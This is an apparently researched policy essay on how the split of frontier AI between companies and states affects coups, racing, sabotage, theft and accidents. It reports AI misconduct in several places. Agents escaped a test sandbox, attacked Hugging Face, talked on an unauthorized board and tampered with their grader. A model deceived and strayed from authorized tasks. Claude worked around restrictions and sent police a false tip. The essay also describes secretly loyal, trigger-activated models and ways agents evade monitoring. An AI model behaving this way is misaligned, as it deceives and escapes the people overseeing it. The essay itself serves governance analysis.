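A threshold on training compute is more likely to apply to a company that discovers a method than to one that copies it, because a follower can use methods that a leader has already tested and so get more from the same compute. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from them.

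A training threshold also misses organizations that download a model and run it, however many chips they use. It misses smaller national projects too, such as South Korea's A.X K1, which took about a fiftieth of the training compute set by California's threshold. If training efficiency improves sixfold a year, a run of that size two years later could match one that would have taken about 7 × 10^25 FLOP with the original methods.

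### Rules based on capability or on the company

One alternative is to regulate what a model can do. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed that developers adopt limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before its later training. Kaplan objects that later training can make a model much more capable without changing this number. A limit on loss would have stopped OpenAI's GPT-4.5 before o3 because GPT-4.5 had a lower loss (0.876 against 0.902), even though it scored lower on Anthropic's version of a general capability index (137 against 149).

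IT之家 reports that Kaplan would rather combine capability scores with direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, measurements of how much AI speeds up research, and outside auditors working at the companies. A regulator can't test a model until it exists, but can estimate a training run's compute before the run starts. So compute thresholds are still useful for deciding which models to test, as long as regulators set them low enough.

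Rules can also apply to the whole company. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026), proposes legislation that would cover risk assessments, testing, embedded evaluators and the speed of AI development. The government could block a model's training or use if the model's capabilities passed set limits without matching safeguards, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Developers would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a highly capable model to improve its successors.

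In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose regulating how a company divides its compute. The company would log every workload, classify it as either research that makes AI more capable or other work, and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, for an outside auditor to check. In their example, slowing down means cutting capability research from 66% of the company's compute to 20%. The company couldn't evade the limit by splitting a large training run into smaller ones, because all of them would count. But the company could hide work on someone else's chips or mislabel it, and Dean and Larsen think the basic version of their plan is too easy to cheat. They estimate that extra auditing could limit the error to about 6%.

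Company rules still need a test for which companies they cover. Recommendations that California's governor released in November would set baseline standards for all AI companies, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). That would avoid the gaps a compute threshold leaves but could bring in a huge number of small businesses. A revenue test like the one in California's current law would exempt them, but it would be a poor way to identify state operators, since a government laboratory can run a very large cluster without selling anything.

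## How the split affects the risk that an operator seizes or abuses power

Whoever operates frontier compute gets the most capable AI first and might use it to seize power illegally. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that a small group could use AI to replace the people whose cooperation a coup normally needs, build hidden loyalties into AI systems, or keep the strongest systems to itself. Filan (2025) interviews Davidson about this threat in *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*.

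The risk could differ between four arrangements: several competing companies, as today; one company far ahead of the others; a single state-led project; and companies that own their compute but take direction from the state. Nobody is known to have carried out an AI-enabled coup, and history provides evidence only about ordinary coups and monopolies, so any comparison rests largely on argument. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* calls some of the mechanisms "decently likely" but stresses how uncertain the scope of the problem is.

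### AI in place of soldiers and staff

The political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 coup attempts between 1950 and 2010, about half of which failed. They included only attempts by soldiers or other state insiders to remove a sitting leader, so their data can't show whether companies are more or less dangerous than governments.

The count also leaves out leaders who try to extend their own power. South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, tried this in December 2024 by declaring martial law and sending troops to parliament. Many of the soldiers were reluctant to use force, and enough legislators got inside to vote against the decree within three hours. The Constitutional Court removed him from office four months later. If Yoon had sent robots that obeyed every order, the legislators might never have reached the chamber. History supports the claim that a coup needs people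 to cooperate, but the claim that AI could replace enough of them is a forecast.

AI is already replacing human work inside the leading developers. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) report in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* that Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026. AI led 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of agents' work a week, or one to two in every thousand. People read about 50 of those flagged, which is at most one in a million of all transcripts. People still set the overall direction of research and make the most important release decisions, but Pistillo and colleagues write that the leading companies expect to automate the whole process by 2027 or 2028.

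Pistillo and colleagues worry mainly about AI agents with harmful goals of their own. But replacing employees with AI agents also removes people who could refuse a chief executive's order or report it. Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers train models to refuse to help anyone seize power. A chief executive who controls training could still order a version that doesn't refuse, and would need fewer people to make it.

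A chief executive with a loyal AI workforce would still have no army and would have to gain control of weapons, perhaps through cyberattacks or by supplying AI to the armed forces. If several companies were at the frontier, the others could help the government defend itself, but if one company were far ahead of its rivals, the government would have to rely on weaker AI. Police could still arrest that company's managers and cut the power to its data centers, unless the police themselves depended on its AI.

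The head of a government with its own AI project already commands the army and the police, and could replace reluctant soldiers with AI without asking any company. A president who relies on private companies needs at least one of them to cooperate, which gives managers and staff a chance to refuse. But one company's refusal doesn't help much if a competitor accepts. OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks hours after the Pentagon turned against Anthropic, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026).

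### Hidden loyalties

In *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, Kwon and colleagues say a model has a secret loyalty if someone has deliberately made it advance a particular person's or organization's interests without telling its users, operators or auditors. The person or organization it serves, called the principal, could be a company executive or a foreign government.

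Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* describes two ways that secret loyalties can vary. A model might become disloyal only when it receives a certain trigger, or it might constantly assess whether the situation offers an opportunity. It might also take one fixed action or decide for itself what to do. A simple version might disable a security system when it receives a password. A much more capable one might help run a ministry honestly for years and then side with its principal in a crisis.

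Researchers have already trained simple secret loyalties into models with published weights, and auditors who could only question the models failed to detect the loyalties. Kwon and colleagues also cite a deployed frontier model that consulted one person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. The description fits xAI's Grok 4, which users saw searching for Elon Musk's posts in July 2025. These examples fall far short of a coup, but they show that developers can build in a bias toward one person and that outsiders may miss it if it is concealed. The concern that such a model could spread through an army or a civil service still rests on argument rather than evidence.

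*AI Integrity* (2026) compares the people and organizations that might plant a secret loyalty. A foreign state has plenty of money but must hack into the developer, recruit an insider or compromise a supplier, and it risks sanctions if caught. An insider already has access to the training system but could go to prison. These deterrents are weaker for the people in charge. A government that secretly alters its own model wouldn't sanction itself, and the threat of prosecution may do little to deter a chief executive who expects the plot to succeed.

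With several private developers, a hidden loyalty in one company's model would affect only that company's customers, and competitors would have the skill and a commercial reason to expose it. If one company led by a wide margin, the same loyalty could reach most of the government and the economy, and few outsiders could test the model properly.

A state-led project could be even harder to inspect, because officials could classify the training data and forbid staff to discuss it. Under state direction, government testers could look for loyalties that a company's leaders had planted in its models, which is better than leaving companies to inspect themselves. But officials could also demand that the models be loyal to the president and order the company to keep quiet. Buying models from several developers, and using each to check the others, would make it harder for either company leaders or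 officials to plant such loyalties.

### Exclusive access to unreleased models

The strongest models already exist only inside the companies that made them. In the Axios report *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, published on November 24, Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources, who said both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones and had found some of them difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Employees were debating whether to keep future frontier models inside the companies, and some wanted to stop training new ones.

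An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. The proof shows that a company's public models may be a poor guide to what it can do, although mathematical ability is different from the ability to overthrow a government.

Anthropic also withheld models from release earlier in the year. In August the company said that its staff used "Model 2" heavily for coding and generating data and that it had no plans to release the model, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Model 2 improved noticeably on released models, but by less than Mythos had in the spring.

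Companies often have good reasons to limit access. When Anthropic withheld Mythos because of its hacking ability, OpenAI was preparing a similar model for only a few companies (Axios, *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks*, 2026). In September, OpenAI planned to release its Astra model broadly but restrict its strongest cyber capabilities to trusted testers at first (Axios, *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*, 2026).

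A LessWrong post, *the coup that arrived early*, argues that even careful limits create the exclusive access that Davidson and colleagues warn about. Its example is Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave selected organizations access to Mythos to secure their software. A small group can end up with abilities that others lack even if nobody in the project has bad intentions. But "coup" is misleading, because sharing a model with many organizations gives Anthropic less exclusive access than keeping it in-house.

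Private ownership makes internal use especially hard to oversee. Under the government's voluntary framework, the deadline for giving officials early access to a model depends on its release date. If a company never releases the model, it has no deadline, even though it can use the model to write code, look for vulnerabilities and build a successor. Anthropic told Mills that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company is also responsible for its own use of its models.

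When several companies compete, each has a reason to sell its best model before the others do. This pressure does not always lead them to release it, since Anthropic and OpenAI were both holding back stronger models at the same time in 2026. Still, their rivalry makes it less likely that either is very far ahead. A company with no close competitor could wait much longer and use its private model to widen its lead. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers the possibility that the first project to build AGI would become a de facto world government if AI progress became fast enough. It also lists much less dramatic outcomes, including competitors soon catching up.

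A state-led project would face even less pressure to share, since it wouldn't need customers. State direction of a company could end the company's exclusive access by giving officials a copy of the model, but it could also leave the two sharing a monopoly. In June, OpenAI and the government together decided who could use GPT-5.6, though for less than two weeks. A permanent restriction would leave most of the country, including opposition parties and the press, with weaker AI than the people in power.

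### Which checks would remain

| Check | Several private companies | One private leader | One state-led project | Companies under state direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courts | Can act against any company | Can act, but shutting down the company may hurt the country | Depend on the government to obey | Can block unlawful orders, often late |
| Elections | Voters choose who regulates the companies | Same, but the company may influence campaigns | Voters can replace the project's political masters | Voters can replace the officials, but not the managers |
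| Rival firms | Can expose abuse and supply alternatives | Have weaker models | Have no frontier models | Still compete, but need the government's approval |
| Staff refusal | Staff can leave for a competitor | Staff have few comparable employers | Secrecy laws can punish leaks | The government can turn to another company |
| Shareholders | Can sell or vote out directors | Same, but dominance is profitable | None | Cannot overrule the government |

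Courts can break up a private monopoly, but slowly. The US government sued Standard Oil, which dominated American oil refining, in 1906, and the Supreme Court ordered its breakup in 1911. The case took longer than the period between ChatGPT's launch and the end of 2026. A court could issue a temporary order much faster, but only if someone told it what was happening inside the company.

Employees are often the only people who could do that. Mills could hardly have written the Axios report without them, and some lawmakers responded to it quickly. Representative Greg Casar wanted the employees to speak directly to the public, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous*. But talking to a reporter is easier than stopping a project. A researcher quoted by Fortune (2026) said the most senior employees were the most worried,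 but companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

Staff can also protect a leader from other checks. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days. The episode shows how much power researchers have while a company needs them, and how weak a board can be without their support.

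Shareholders are probably the least reliable private check. Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes at Meta, so other investors can't replace him. Anthropic's shares fell below their offering price in premarket trading on the day of the Axios report, according to IBTimes UK, but there is no evidence that the report caused the fall. Investors may punish a company for a scandal or a dangerous product, but they have less reason to object to a monopoly that makes them richer.

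### The case for and against a single Western project

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) is the most detailed discussion of how centralizing AI development would affect the balance of power. It compares having several projects in the United States and allied countries with merging them into one. Forethought thinks a merger would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power, but calls this conclusion very uncertain.

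A merged project would have more resources than any one of the companies it replaced, and no domestic competitor would have the expertise to spot misconduct. The rest of society would also get worse AI. Competing companies have to offer good models at low prices to keep their customers, while a monopoly could sell old models and keep the best one for itself. The project would also become closer to the government, because a president can work much more closely with one project than with five. This would leave fewer people able to refuse an unlawful plan.

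Forethought considered ways to limit a single project's power. The project could do only pretraining and safety testing, then give its models to private companies that would adapt them and sell access. Congress could forbid it to lobby, buy political advertising or invest in the media, and could require it to publish its capabilities and risk assessments. But a government could cancel these rules, and a monopoly could then stop selling access, unlike a company that has to compete for customers to survive. Forethought had seen no plan strong enough to stop a very powerful project from ignoring its limits.

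Forethought argues that more than one frontier project can survive if revenue is high enough, even though the rising cost of training is usually said to make a single project inevitable. If a project costs $100 billion and the market for AGI is worth $250 billion, two projects can each earn $125 billion and make a profit. A government could also stop the leader from pulling too far ahead by making it sell the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best one. Effective compute includes gains from better training methods as well as from additional chips.

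Supporters of a single project also point out that every extra project has leaders who might abuse it. If the leaders of each project are equally likely to attempt a takeover, five projects would produce about five times as many attempts as one, so five would be safer only if each attempt were less than a fifth as likely to succeed. That seems plausible while the companies have similar models and no soldiers, but doubtful if one of them gets far ahead. Neither side has data to estimate how likely a takeover attempt is or how likely it is to succeed.

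Forethought says it could be wrong about, among other things, the effects on security and on racing with China. It puts the probability of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, a lower estimate than many supporters of centralization give. Someone who thinks misaligned AI is a much greater danger than dictatorship could accept all of Forethought's arguments about power and still want one project. Forethought thinks the difference between a good and a bad version of either arrangement matters more than the number of projects.

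### Public accountability and corporate power

Defenders of public ownership argue that voters can remove a government but not a chief executive. Schneier and Sanders expect democratic oversight to make the most important models more open and more responsive to the public than to shareholders. Their plan would also avoid some of the dangers of a single secret project by separating the national laboratories that develop models from the local or regional utilities that own the compute. A president who wanted to misuse both would need the cooperation of many separate bodies, a protection that the secure government site Aschenbrenner expected would not offer.

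Critics answer that elections are a check only if the government can't use AI to undermine them. Private companies face a state that can tax, prosecute or close them, but nobody in the country has comparable power over the state. If the state also controls the best AI, it depends less on the officials, soldiers and taxpayers who can now limit it by refusing to cooperate. In an interview introduced by Zershaaneh Qureshi, Hadshar warns that checks and balances developed over centuries to work at human speed may not work on AI workforces. She thinks a small elite could gain extreme power without a coup, while elections continued but mattered less and less.

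The other side can also cite history, since companies have sometimes governed. The East India Company ruled much of India with its own army until the British government took over in 1858. Segal argues in *The AI Balance of Power* that technology companies' influence is becoming comparable, in some respects, to that of countries. US private investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024, about 33 times what the federal government spent on nondefense AI research and development in fiscal 2025. This gap helps explain why companies often understand frontier models better than the officials who regulate them.

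Money and expertise haven't given American developers power over their own government. In June, Anthropic withdrew its two best models because of a letter from the Commerce Department, which a company able to defy the state would probably not have done. Segal's claim that superintelligence would let companies seize power with cyberattacks or new weapons concerns much stronger systems than the public ones of 2026.

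Segal warns that a company could cut weaker countries off from compute, data or models during a dispute over taxes or content moderation. In June they lost access because of an order from Washington, but a company could make the same decision for its own reasons. A country could switch if it had several suppliers. If a single company or American project had the only frontier model, the country would have to accept its terms or use a weaker model.

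## How the split affects racing, sabotage, theft and accidents

A coup requires someone who wants power, but frontier AI could also do great harm through a race, sabotage, theft or an accident, even if everyone running an operator meant well. Having more operators makes a pause harder to maintain and theft more likely, but it can also make sabotage harder. Whether the operators are companies or states affects who can stop a race and who finds out about an accident.

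### Racing

Companies race for customers and investors while states race for military advantage, but either kind of operator risks falling behind if it slows down alone. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that senior employees of several leading developers signed a statement in July 2026 acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development.

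A pause is harder to keep when there are more operators. If each had an independent 90% chance of keeping its promise, a pause would hold 81% of the time with two operators and 59% with five. But a government can force all the companies under its laws to slow down together, while no higher authority can force the United States and China to do so. A pause by agreement is therefore easier among companies than between states, provided the government wants one.

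The leading developers tried to arrange a joint slowdown in September. On September 12 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Within nine hours the four biggest developers had all endorsed the idea, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Six days later, paying users of their chatbots sued them under antitrust law. The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down on its own. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that courts can treat a joint slowdown as an agreement between competitors to restrict output, and that existing exemptions offer only partial protection.

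The companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption, which the Trump administration dismissed as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. They signed a voluntary accord at the White House on September 29, but two months later there was still no new law and no real enforcement (Ya Libnan, *AI leaders beg*, 2026). CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the signatories agreed on December 3 to hire external safety auditors by the end of the year. Auditors may catch a dangerous model, but hiring them doesn't limit how fast a company trains new ones.

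Companies can also pause alone, at least briefly. Anthropic postponed the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of six weeks or more. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see when training starts. There is some evidence for the delay, however, because Anthropic disclosed it to investors in its October share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. A state project doesn't issue a prospectus, so a rival government would need spies or inspectors to learn whether it had stopped.

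Military competition already makes a commercial pause harder. President Trump rejected calls for a slowdown for fear of losing ground to China, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research*. In ChinaTalk's view, this fear is exaggerated because Chinese developers learn so much from new American models. If American companies held their models back for an extra six months, Chinese companies would go about six months without new ones to learn from. Limits on compute or on automated research would shrink the United States' lead but probably not eliminate it.

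Merging the American developers into one project would remove most of the commercial race. Forethought can't tell whether it would make the race with China better or worse. Pooled compute might give the United States a larger lead and more time to pause later. But China might respond by merging its own developers, and a project that began as a way to beat China would be politically hard to stop at the crucial moment.

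### Sabotage

A state that expects to lose the race might attack the leader. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) built a theory of deterrence on this possibility in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They think a state with the only superintelligence could dominate its rivals, or lose control of the AI and endanger everyone. Because either outcome would threaten the rivals' survival, they predict that the rivals would disable the project before it succeeded. If every state knows this, none will dare to bid openly for dominance. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

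*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes how sabotage could escalate from cyberattacks and tampering with models to the destruction of data centers or chip supply chains.

Hendrycks and colleagues warn that an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence would be visible and provocative. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) points out that frontier data centers are so large and give off so much heat that a government can't easily put them underground. A company with an equally large cluster can say it serves customers, which is usually at least partly true, but a government can't give that explanation for a state project, especially if Congress funded it to win a race.

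Private ownership wouldn't protect a company that did the same work, though. Hendrycks and Khoja most want to deter fully autonomous AI research, in which a huge fleet of AI systems designs the next generation, and they note that most frontier companies plan to do this. A company could therefore start this research before any state project existed.

Hendrycks and colleagues would spare data centers that serve consumers. That would be difficult because the same chips can serve customers one day and train a model the next. The war with Iran also suggests that an attacker may not try to distinguish between these uses. On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones directly struck two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates, and a nearby explosion damaged a third in Bahrain (Tom's Hardware, *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*). The attacks disrupted banking and payments (Kahn 2026, *Iran's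 attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*).

Georgia Tech's *Why Iran Targeted Amazon Data Centers* calls Iran's strikes on Amazon sites in Bahrain and the UAE the first time a country has deliberately targeted commercial data centers in wartime, though Iran's intention at the Bahrain site is less clear. The sites were not purely civilian, since the US military uses Amazon's cloud for an unclassified version of Claude, according to *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*. A government that rents private compute may make the company it rents from a target. But Iran was already at war with the United States and was hitting nearby targets, so its strikes are weak evidence that China would bomb a data center in Texas in peacetime to stop a training run.

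Critics doubt such threats would be credible. Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at the think tank RAND, argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons (Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*). Neither would have intelligence good enough to justify starting a war, and there is no obvious moment to attack. Mazarr fears a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror" in which each side studies the other's progress with near-paranoia.

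Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, compare MAIM with nuclear deterrence. A missile launch is easy to recognize, but AI improves in small steps, and a rival may not know which step should trigger an attack. The victim of an attack could rebuild a data center or move the training run elsewhere. It might also strike back. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. A potential attacker might rather risk American dominance than nuclear war.

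Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM doesn't depend on retaliation, because states would act before a rival succeeded. They also think vague red lines can deter. The United States, for example, has never specified exactly which cyberattack would bring a nuclear response. They expect autonomous research to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to react. Another critic, David Abecassis, thinks it could take days or weeks, in which case a rival might notice too late.

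The number of operators matters here because a saboteur has to stop all of them. If a covert attack on a training run had a 60% chance of success, a rival would have a 60% chance of disabling a single national project but only about an 8% chance (0.6^5) of disabling five independent companies. Mazarr's own proposal includes dispersing and hiding AI infrastructure, and Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also want to make it more resilient. Moving all frontier training to one secure government site would instead concentrate the infrastructure.

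Having many companies run AI compute wouldn't protect against an attack on something they all need. Forethought suggests China might respond to a centralized American project by blockading Taiwan, which would cut off chips to both private and public operators.

### Theft and misuse

A thief needs to steal a model from only one operator. Suppose each operator has a 5% chance of having its model stolen in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one theft among *n* operators is then 1 − 0.95^*n*, or about 23% with five operators and 64% with twenty.

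The 5% figure is invented, and the true one depends on who is trying to steal the model. RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* defines five levels of security, from keeping out amateurs to withstanding the top-priority operations of the most capable states. A company might be safe from criminals but have little protection against China. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites RAND's finding that stopping determined states may be impossible without government help. Wildeford and Delaney think China could very likely steal a current model if it wanted to, and Hendrycks and colleagues think security against a superpower is implausible.

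A state project would have better security but would probably face more determined thieves. Suppose five companies each face one serious theft attempt a year, with a 5% chance of success. The chance that at least one of them loses its model is about 23% a year. A government site that cut the success rate to 1% per attempt would have about a 10% chance of losing its model if it faced ten attempts a year, but the same 23% chance if it faced 26. Forethought is also unsure which effect would be larger. It expects centralization to protect models better against less skilled thieves than against China, which has the most skill and would then have an even stronger motive.

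A single project could also be easier to attack if it grew large enough, because each extra employee and building gives a spy another way in. The government could make private companies safer without merging them, by providing security or setting strict standards.

The losses wouldn't be independent if several developers used the same cloud company or software supplier. Suppose a common supplier has a 3% chance each year of a breach that exposes every developer's model, and each developer's other weaknesses bring its total risk to 5%. The chance of at least one loss would be lower than in the independent case:

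| Assumption | One operator | Five operators | Twenty operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% risk each, independent | 5% | 23% | 64% |
| 5% risk each, including a 3% shared risk | 5% | 13% | 36% |
| 50% risk each, independent | 50% | 97% | over 99.9% |

If the risks were independent, the chance of five developers all losing their models in the same year would be about one in three million. With the shared supplier, it is at least 3%. The last row covers a serious effort by a capable state. At least one of the five companies is then almost certain to lose a model, but a single project that is no better protected still has a 50% chance of losing its own.

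Anthropic has been working on both kinds of weakness. It fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, set up restricted computing environments for its most sensitive models, and replaced some outside software with its own, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*. Replacing outside software reduces its exposure to a shared supplier, but its own software may have flaws that nobody else has found.

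The spread of sovereign projects adds much less to the risk of theft than might be expected from their number, because not every operator has a model worth stealing. CNAS finds that all the government-backed models trained from scratch are far behind the frontier, and that about two-thirds have fewer than 70 billion parameters. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion.

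Misuse depends more on who can use a model than on who owns the chips. A company that sells access to millions of people has to catch the few who want help with a cyberattack. Anthropic has delayed the general release of some frontier models until its systems for detecting misuse improve. A state project that sold nothing to the public would avoid most of this risk, but officials could misuse the model themselves, for example to stage a coup. With more operators, a criminal is more likely to find one with poor safeguards, and anyone who steals a model can remove its safeguards.

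### Accidents and loss of control

The most serious known accident of 2026 happened at a private company. In July, about 1,200 AI agents escaped from an isolated environment where OpenAI was testing their hacking ability. Holland & Knight reports that roughly 95% of them ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. Hundreds attacked the infrastructure of the AI hosting company Hugging Face. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorized message board and tried to tamper with the system grading them. OpenAI paused work on its next-generation Astra model and also paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn by trial and error.

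Reuters reported in September, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that OpenAI had canceled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a finished model, because it fell short in alignment tests. The model reportedly deceived people more and had trouble keeping to authorized tasks. This shows that a commercial developer can hold back a product despite the pressure to sell it, although OpenAI released a successor in November.

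Anthropic's October report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, describes smaller accidents. Claude took unintended actions on real websites, some belonging to US government agencies, and in most cases it worked around a restriction instead of stopping. One Claude model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The police objected that Anthropic had taken two months to detect and report it. Anthropic described the overall impact as minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

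With more operators, such accidents can happen in more places, and a small developer may have fewer people watching for them. But an accident at one company can warn the others if they hear about it. Amodei cited the Hugging Face attack as a reason for the whole industry to slow down.

Outside evaluators make it harder for a company to keep an accident secret. Anthropic announced in October that six employees of the evaluator METR would have employee-like access to the company. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but can't veto the reports. OpenAI made agreements with four outside evaluators in November that let it redact confidential information and ask for delays. Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, welcomes the access but says the evaluators haven't received everything the companies promised, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual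 property.

Even limited access has been useful. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, from October, identified several ways an AI agent could avoid OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI wasn't monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when the testing began, but it now monitors all of them for its most capable models.

A state project could classify information about its accidents. It would also have less contact with customers, journalists and other companies, who sometimes notice an accident first. The Soviet Union didn't acknowledge the 1957 explosion at its Mayak plutonium plant until 1989. But companies also hide dangers. Homeland Security News Wire cites Boeing, which concealed the limitations of its 737 Max while trying to catch up with Airbus.

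In theory, a state project could be more careful, since it wouldn't lose customers by delaying a model for six months. It could also keep its models off the public internet, which would have prevented Claude's false tip. But the project would probably exist because officials feared a foreign rival, and that fear could lead them to take the same shortcuts as a company short of revenue. Weaker commercial pressure would make up for the secrecy only if military pressure was also weak.

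Secrecy could do less harm if evaluators had security clearances, could inspect training runs, and reported to Congress as well as to the project's managers. They couldn't warn the public about everything they found, but they could tell someone with the power to stop the project. A state project without such evaluators would have to rely on its own staff to report mistakes to the people who might have ordered the work.
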